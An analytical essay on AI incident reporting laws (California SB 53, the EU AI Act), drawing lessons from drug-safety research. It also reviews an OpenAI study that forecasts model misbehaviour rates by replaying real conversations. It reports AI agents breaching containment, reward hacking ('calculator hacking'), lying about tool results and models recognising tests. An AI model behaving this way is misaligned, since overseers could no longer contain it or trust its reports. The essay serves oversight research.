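A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, since an office that received reports of every minor breach might overlook the serious ones. But this incident affected another company, and the state would not have learned of it from the mandatory reports if OpenAI had kept quiet.

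The EU duty was also unclear. LawAI points out that "property" in the AI Act may mean only physical objects, and that the Act may not cover a model used only inside the company. OpenAI had a stronger reason to report because it had also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released while the incident was under way. It did not report an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded a public software registry with packages. The number of reports the AI Office receives therefore depends partly on how each company's lawyers read the definition.

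### When no reports means that nobody looked

When KQED covered the incident in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a containment failure. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that developers quickly identified incidents at other firms that had not been "previously discovered or disclosed".

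Someone comparing developers just before those disclosures would have counted no containment failures at Meta. The count rose because Meta made a disclosure, and perhaps also because it searched its records for this kind of failure for the first time. Companies that made no disclosure may have searched and found nothing, found something and kept it private, or never searched.

Matias and Zhang's phrase covers both incidents that nobody had noticed and incidents that a company had noticed but not disclosed. Better monitoring would help with the first kind, and a stronger duty to report would help with the second. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to know when staff first noticed the incident and what prompted them to look.

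California's deadline could discourage developers from looking for incidents, because the 15 days start only when the developer discovers one. A company that doesn't search its logs may never have a deadline to meet. LawAI recommends requiring reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. LawAI notes that a company can limit what it has to send by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

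Developers could publish the results of searches that find no incidents. A statement such as "We checked all 40 million agent runs since January and found no unauthorised access" is much better evidence that none occurred than the absence of a report, especially if an outsider has tested the search on planted examples.

An outside investigation can also leave important periods unexamined. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood studied 18 days of the OpenAI incident, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded. So they couldn't determine whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings or noticed them and carried on.

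### What drug researchers could measure

Drug regulation is a useful comparison because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees trial results before it approves a drug and receives reports of harm afterwards. Researchers have used both kinds of record to study selective publication, late discoveries and under-reporting.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and compared the FDA's judgement of each trial with what appeared in journals.

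| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94 per cent) appeared positive, but the FDA considered only 51 per cent of all the trials positive. Selective publication also made the drugs look 32 per cent more effective overall than they did in the FDA's data.

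System cards might be similarly selective about failures, but nobody outside the companies can calculate how much. Turner and colleagues could make that calculation for drug trials because companies seeking approval had to submit their trials to the FDA, including plans that named the main outcome in advance. The researchers found some of the FDA's reviews on its website and got others from colleagues who had used the Freedom of Information Act. California exempts its AI incident reports from public records requests, so researchers can't get them that way.

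In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological treatments for a median of 11.7 years. Of these, 71 (32 per cent) had at least one safety event after approval. There were 123 events: three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 safety communications. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

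Trials often miss rare or delayed side effects because they are small and short. Downing and colleagues note that most of the main trials behind approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 patients has a particular side effect, it could still affect about one patient in 330.

The 32 per cent doesn't measure how often testing missed a risk. Regulators decide when to require a boxed warning, and the warning can concern a risk that earlier trials had shown signs of. The study also doesn't count the harmful effects that testing caught in these drugs, or the dangerous drugs that were never approved. But it began with a complete list of approved products and their approval dates, and used official records to identify which ones later had safety problems. AI researchers could copy that part by listing every frontier model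 released in a given year and following each one for the same length of time.

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated what share of reactions went unreported. The median share was 94 per cent, so only about one reaction in 17 was reported. Serious reactions were not reliably reported more often. The median share of serious or severe reactions that went unreported was 80 per cent in some studies of general practice, but 95 per cent in some hospital studies.

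Researchers could make these estimates because they had a more thorough count, for example from closely monitoring patients, to compare with doctors' reports. For AI, an independent auditor could search a sample of production traffic and check how many of the failures it found also appeared in the developer's reports.

A year without reports is stronger evidence that nothing happened if developers report most of their incidents. Suppose an analyst thinks a developer is equally likely to have had one reportable incident last year or none. If developers report 90 per cent of incidents, a year without reports lowers the chance that there was one to 9 per cent. If they report only 6 per cent, the chance falls only to 48 per cent. The analyst can't assume that the 6 per cent drug figure applies to AI developers, because it mostly describes busy doctors, who were often under no legal duty to report.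 But nobody has measured the rate for AI developers, so the analyst can't assume 90 per cent either.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A drug stays much the same after approval, but AI developers often update their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. For the median affected drug, the first serious problem took 4.2 years to appear. If a problem with an AI model took that long, the version that passed the original tests would probably have been replaced. An AI regulator would therefore need to record which version was involved in each incident.

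Researchers set a drug trial's questions in advance, so a regulator with a list of trials can see which ones a company never published. Red teamers decide what to try next as they learn about the model, so they can't list every attack beforehand. Developers could still register each exercise's dates, scope and model version before it begins. A regulator could then notice if an entire exercise was missing from the published account, but not if a developer left out individual findings.

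Disclosure can also be riskier for AI than for drugs. Publishing a working jailbreak helps people misuse the model, while warning that a pill can damage the liver doesn't make the pill more dangerous.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can often search records of what the model did, subject to privacy limits and how long it keeps the data. This gives it an advantage over drug companies, which rarely see patients take their pills. Developers don't have these records for open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Matias and Zhang therefore argue that reporting should extend to the companies that build products on models and deploy them.

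The EU's AI Office may be the closest equivalent to the FDA here. Developers that follow the code must send it a report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards before putting the model on the market, and must report serious incidents afterwards. The office could compare these documents and count how many incidents involved a weakness the developer had already described. The results would be limited by what companies chose to include, but outsiders can't make even this comparison. They would learn the results only if the office published them.

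### Should the public see individual incidents?

Several proposals would require developers to report more. LawAI wants California to require reports of stolen weights, models that get around their developers' controls, and autonomous cyberattacks, whether or not anyone is harmed. It prefers these categories because they are observable events and don't require a judgement about catastrophic risk. It would also require reports of near misses and let the state compel records and testimony.

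OpenAI's proposal is narrower. OpenAI has asked California to cover conduct by models still in training or evaluation that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A model that escaped its test environment but did nothing to anyone else's systems would count under LawAI's proposal but might not under OpenAI's.

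Both proposals mainly concern what developers tell officials. LawAI's proposal would also let the state warn other developers confidentially and publish anonymised findings. Stanford HAI, by contrast, proposes a public system for adverse-event reporting.

The case for publishing individual incidents is that totals are nearly useless for judging red teaming. If California's first summary reports four incidents, a reader won't know whether they involved one model or four, or whether testers had seen the same weaknesses before launch. The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, but independent researchers can't check or reanalyse evidence that only officials have seen.

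The antidepressant study strengthens this argument. The FDA already had the unfavourable trials, yet the journals still gave doctors a misleading picture, and it took outside researchers to measure the bias. Other developers would also benefit from seeing reports of individual incidents, since their models may have the same weakness, but SB 53 doesn't authorise California to share the reports with them.

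Opponents can reasonably reply that publication would reduce reporting. A company that expects each report to end up in the news or in a lawsuit has a reason to interpret the legal definition narrowly or avoid searching its logs. Aviation regulators address this by giving people who report protection from sanctions, and LawAI suggests a similar safe harbour for AI. The EU has taken a smaller step. The Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

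Early reports can also be wrong. A developer with 72 hours to report may not yet know which model was responsible or what damage it did. California lets developers correct their reports but doesn't require them to. Anonymity offers limited protection. Few companies train models this large, so a description detailed enough to match with a test finding would often identify the developer. Publishing the reports, like publishing counts of test findings, may also make the most diligent companies look the worst.

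These objections seem to justify delay and care more than permanent secrecy. The FDA publishes data from individual adverse-event reports without patients' names, and warns that a report doesn't prove the drug caused the harm. An AI regulator could receive a confidential report within days, then publish a short entry once the developer had fixed the problem or after a set period, such as six months. The entry could leave out the prompts and technical methods but include the model version, the date of the incident, the date staff noticed it and the type of harm.

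The entry should also state whether anyone had recorded the weakness before launch. Companies would probably resist this part of the entry most because of the legal risk. A regulator could initially keep the answers for individual incidents confidential and publish only how many answers were "yes", "no" or "unknown" across all developers. This would be less useful than a full public record, but it would begin to separate weaknesses that testing missed from those that developers knowingly shipped.

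## What does the same measurement show before and after release?

Comparisons between testing and use usually combine records that different people made for different purposes, such as a red teamer's notes and a newspaper report. A developer can avoid much of this problem by measuring the same behaviour in the same way before and after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attempt to do this at OpenAI. The method, called deployment simulation, reruns old conversations using a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave after release.

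### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. Staff take a random sample of the messages that users recently sent to GPT-5.2, along with the conversation before each one. GPT-5.4 then writes a new reply to each message in place of GPT-5.2's. Software removes account details and other identifying information beforehand.

A language model then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on OpenAI's list. Staff add any that matter to the list, write grading instructions for every category, and freeze those instructions. Another language model, the grader, applies them to each reply. If it flags 25 of every 100,000 replies as hateful, OpenAI forecasts that GPT-5.4 will produce hateful replies at that rate after launch.

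After GPT-5.4 is released, staff run the same grader on a sample of its replies to users. They check whether any new kind of misbehaviour has appeared, whether the forecast correctly predicted which known kinds would become more common and which less, and how close the forecast rates were to the observed ones.

Using the same measurement before and after release addresses several of the earlier problems. The grading instructions act as a matching rule that nobody can adjust after seeing the results. Both measurements are rates per 100,000 replies, so a model doesn't look worse just because more people use it. If a developer also registers its forecasts publicly, it can't quietly leave out the ones that failed.

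Some grader errors cancel out too. If the grader overlooks half of all hateful replies, both rates will be half their true values, and the forecast will still match. The errors matter more when a developer compares two models, because the grader may make different mistakes on each. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a likely example. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other.

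The method doesn't account for severity, since a mildly hateful reply counts the same as a vicious one. It also doesn't separate failures that red teamers caught from those they missed. A developer could partly separate them by running the simulation before and after a fix. If the forecast for some failure fell from 40 to 10 per 100,000 replies, the fix would appear to have removed three-quarters of those failures. The developer would then have to compare the second forecast with real use, because comparing the first would make a successful fix look like a bad forecast.

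### How accurate were the forecasts?

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they reply. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour, ranging from hateful content to false statements about work the model had done. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

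They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One was OpenAI's usual Challenging Prompts test, which uses real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, and covers only nine of the categories. The other was to assume that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

The simulation was good at forecasting the direction of large changes. In the nine categories that Challenging Prompts covers, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across three releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven. Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so the test forecast no change, but the rate in real use changed each time.

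The authors' short forum post, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes the 12 out of 13 (92 per cent) result to the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. With smaller changes included, the simulation got 20 out of 27 right across the three releases and Challenging Prompts got 16.

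Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
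| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did best at forecasting lying about tools, which means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. The rate more than tripled. The simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly, whereas assuming no change would have missed the increase.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error across all the forecasts at a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10, a forecast with that error is 15 or about 6.7. The published rates for GPT-5.4 alone give about the same median error, but so does using the GPT-5.2 rates as the forecasts. Nine of the 20 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, so the old rate was a fairly good guess for those.

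For the formal test, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the actual result. If the grader flagged K of N real replies, a forecast rate of p gets the score

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and a lower score is better. The researchers then averaged the scores over the categories. On this measure the simulation did no better than assuming no change. It had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse.

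The simulation looks stronger among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer than the assumption of no change in eight. But this selection favours the simulation, because the assumption of no change is wrong by at least that factor in all 11. Nobody knows before launch which categories will change that much.

### What the researchers changed along the way

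Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, about six weeks after release. After looking at the results, they found and corrected two errors. The table shows how many categories the simulation won at each stage, with the p-value for the difference in average scores. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large advantage.

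| Stage | Against assuming no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| New forecasts, 20 April | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The forecasts actually made before the release did not clearly beat either alternative. The April forecasts clearly beat Challenging Prompts, but part of that advantage came from a mistake that made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. The researchers made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation.

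The other error was a copying mistake in the registration, which listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting this one number turned a slight average advantage over the assumption of no change into a slight disadvantage. An average over 20 categories can evidently depend on one or two of the most common ones.

The researchers say that nobody on the team looked at the validation results until 21 April. Outsiders can check the registration dates but not this statement, and they can't tell whether six weeks of public use gave the team a general impression of how GPT-5.4 behaved. Still, the researchers report all three stages and admit that both mistakes favoured their own method, which makes their account more credible.

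### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, where a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward during training without doing what its developer wanted.

The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, when OpenAI was not yet tracking it. The researchers later simulated that release and found that their automated search would have revealed the problem before launch. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the releases they studied. They call this evidence limited because it involves a single, fairly common behaviour. They also knew about the behaviour before they ran the simulation, which makes the result less convincing than if the search had found an unknown problem.

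By the time of GPT-5.4, calculator hacking was already a named category with a grader. The simulation forecast that its rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2. In a sample of 700,000 replies, the grader would have flagged about 246 cases, compared with about 12 implied by the forecast.

Testers knew about this failure before it shipped, so a tally of catches and misses would not include it as a miss. But they underestimated its rate by a factor of 21. For a developer deciding whether to delay a launch, an error like that could matter as much as not knowing about the failure at all.

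The scoring formula gives the calculator hacking error fairly little weight because that failure was not among the most common. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of only 2.5 but hurt the average score more.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in ChatGPT, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed real GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations matched real use, so any difference in the rate had to come from the simulation or chance.

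Suppose a failure's true rate is 40 per 100,000 replies. If replaying the new model's own conversations gives a rate of 20, the simulated conditions have halved the measured rate. If replaying the previous model's conversations gives 16, the older conversations have lowered it by a further fifth. The full forecast is then too low by a factor of 2.5. In other cases, one error can raise the estimate while the other lowers it, so a forecast may be accurate partly by luck.

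Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulated conditions. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this problem. This is fairly good news for the method, because a developer can improve its software more easily than predict what users will ask.

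Rates also changed after launch. The researchers tracked each category of misbehaviour week by week in the earlier releases. For a typical category, the rate varied more within a release than between releases, although the largest changes came between releases. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while the models were in use, and users' habits may have changed as well. The study can't separate these causes.

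A model therefore doesn't have one true failure rate for a forecast to match. The GPT-5.4 comparison used the second and third weeks after launch, and the same forecasts might have looked better or worse against other weeks. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations available, because theirs came from a longer period. An analyst could also report the range of weekly rates next to each forecast. If the rate normally varies from week to week by a factor of two, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 1.5 is about as good as anyone could expect.

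### Conversations that the simulation never sees

The study included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, and the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. People who plan to misuse a model may well avoid sharing their data, so the sample could understate deliberate misuse. The forecasts and the later measurements had the same gaps, so a good match between them provides no evidence about the excluded traffic.

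The new model also writes only one reply in each conversation, after earlier replies by the old model, so a model that gradually encouraged a user to depend on it would have little chance to do so. The forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three, though this may have had other causes. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

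Like any random sample, this one misses most rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The study's finding that GPT-5.4 showed no new kind of misalignment covers only kinds that occur at least once in about 35,000 replies. It also depends on the automated search finding every new kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. Nobody has tested that assumption thoroughly, and calculator hacking is the only example that supports it. Red teamers will still have to look directly for the rarest and most dangerous failures.

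### Can the model tell that it is in a simulation?

Replaying real conversations should make it harder for a model to recognise a test and change its behaviour. To test this, the study compared real GPT-5.2 conversations, simulated ones, and several traditional tests on three measures of evaluation awareness.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
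| The model's reasoning mentions that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |
| The model's reasoning discusses graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The first row comes from a separate copy of the model that read each conversation afterwards and judged whether it was a test, so the row doesn't show what the model was thinking when it replied. That copy relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

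The other two rows come from the reasoning of the model that wrote the reply, where the simulation produced slightly *less* awareness than real use. A comment under the forum post suggests this is because models tend to mention tests when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens less often in a simulation without realistic tools. If so, the low figure reflects a small flaw in the simulation.

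### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs and contact other services. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model make up the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given Codex. This model had access to what had happened in the original task and could run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time. It could also look up past tool responses and had read-only access to online services.

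In the realism test, a language model saw the real and simulated versions of the same task and had to choose which was real. A model that can't tell them apart should choose the simulated version half the time. The model chose it in 11.6 per cent of cases when the tool simulator had none of this extra information, and in 49.5 per cent when the simulator had all of it.

Results for later models are less reassuring. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports that the judge chose the simulated version in 42.6 per cent of comparisons. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original tasks. The last figure isn't directly comparable because the original tasks came from a mixture of models. OpenAI considers the judge's choices more informative.

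Astra received only about half as many severe flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Awareness of being tested doesn't seem to explain the difference, which was slightly larger when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. But this check misses any awareness that a model doesn't write down, and Astra has some control over what it writes in its reasoning.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

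Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. The users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations released. OpenAI's researchers replayed about 100,000 of these chats with newer models and compared the results with real ChatGPT traffic.

Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the ChatGPT conversations. But the WildChat forecasts still correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

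*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives more detail and includes two older models. WildChat conversations produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the chats were years older than the behaviour. But 95 per cent of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the true rate, so if the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000, the true rate could be about one or about a hundred.

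The average also hides a large difference between categories. Sheahan and Carroll picked out six that seemed most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the chats sampled from WildChat contained no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent were just a greeting, so the sample gives an agent little to do. WildChat is therefore a poor basis for forecasts about agents, though it may be good enough for checking how a chatbot handles hateful requests.

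External researchers usually can't read a model's raw reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for forecasts of concealed uncertainty, probably because a grader often has to see the model's doubts to know that the model hid them.

Sheahan and Carroll also tried the method on 15 models from four companies, using 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations, its ranking agreed with Petri's on 53 of 55 pairs. This agreement doesn't show that either ranking matches what happens in use. An OpenAI model did the grading and may have favoured its own company's models. Checking the ranking against real use would require the other companies' traffic, which only they have.

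Outside researchers need the developer's help to check any forecast they make. A researcher with early access to a model could replay WildChat conversations and register the results before launch, but the developer would then have to run the same grader on real traffic and publish the rates. The developer could do this without sharing any conversations.

### Did later system cards check their forecasts?

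A forecast is most useful if the developer checks it after launch. OpenAI has kept publishing forecasts, but there is little record of it checking them.

The GPT-5.5 card, published in April 2026, gave estimates from simulated conversations and warned that they were experimental and sometimes significantly biased. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said OpenAI could not fairly validate those estimates because it had since changed the simulation too much. OpenAI promised to prioritize such checks in future cards.

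The first card estimated that GPT-5.5 would break OpenAI's harassment policy in about 56 of every 100,000 replies. The second estimated 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but simulating both models in the same way showed no significant change in harassment. Most of the apparent sixfold improvement between the cards therefore probably came from the new method rather than the new model.

The GPT-5.6 card made new forecasts for Sol in ChatGPT, predicting about 40 per cent more disallowed sexual content than with GPT-5.5, about 40 per cent fewer bad replies on mental health, and little change in disallowed content overall. OpenAI tested many categories without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two of the changes it called significant may be due to chance. The simulation also found no calculator hacking. The earlier simulation badly underestimated that behaviour, so this result needs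 checking against real use more than any other.

The card contains one partial check of simulated results against actual use. In simulated coding tasks inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took severe misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI wrote that it saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored staff using the model. This suggests the simulated results matched the direction of the change for agents too, but the card gives no rates for the monitored use, and OpenAI had not registered a forecast beforehand.

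The safety and alignment sections of the September card for GPT-6 Astra don't report how the ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol turned out, though the card would have been a natural place to do so. They contain a new simulation, but it covers only Codex tasks inside OpenAI, and OpenAI cautions that the results are not a direct measure of safety for outside users.

OpenAI has good reason to keep improving its simulation, since freezing its methods for years would leave known flaws in place. It could still keep a copy of the old grader and sampling rules and run them once on the new model's traffic, alongside their replacements. The GPT-5.4 study collected its data in the third week after launch, so the next system card could easily include the results.
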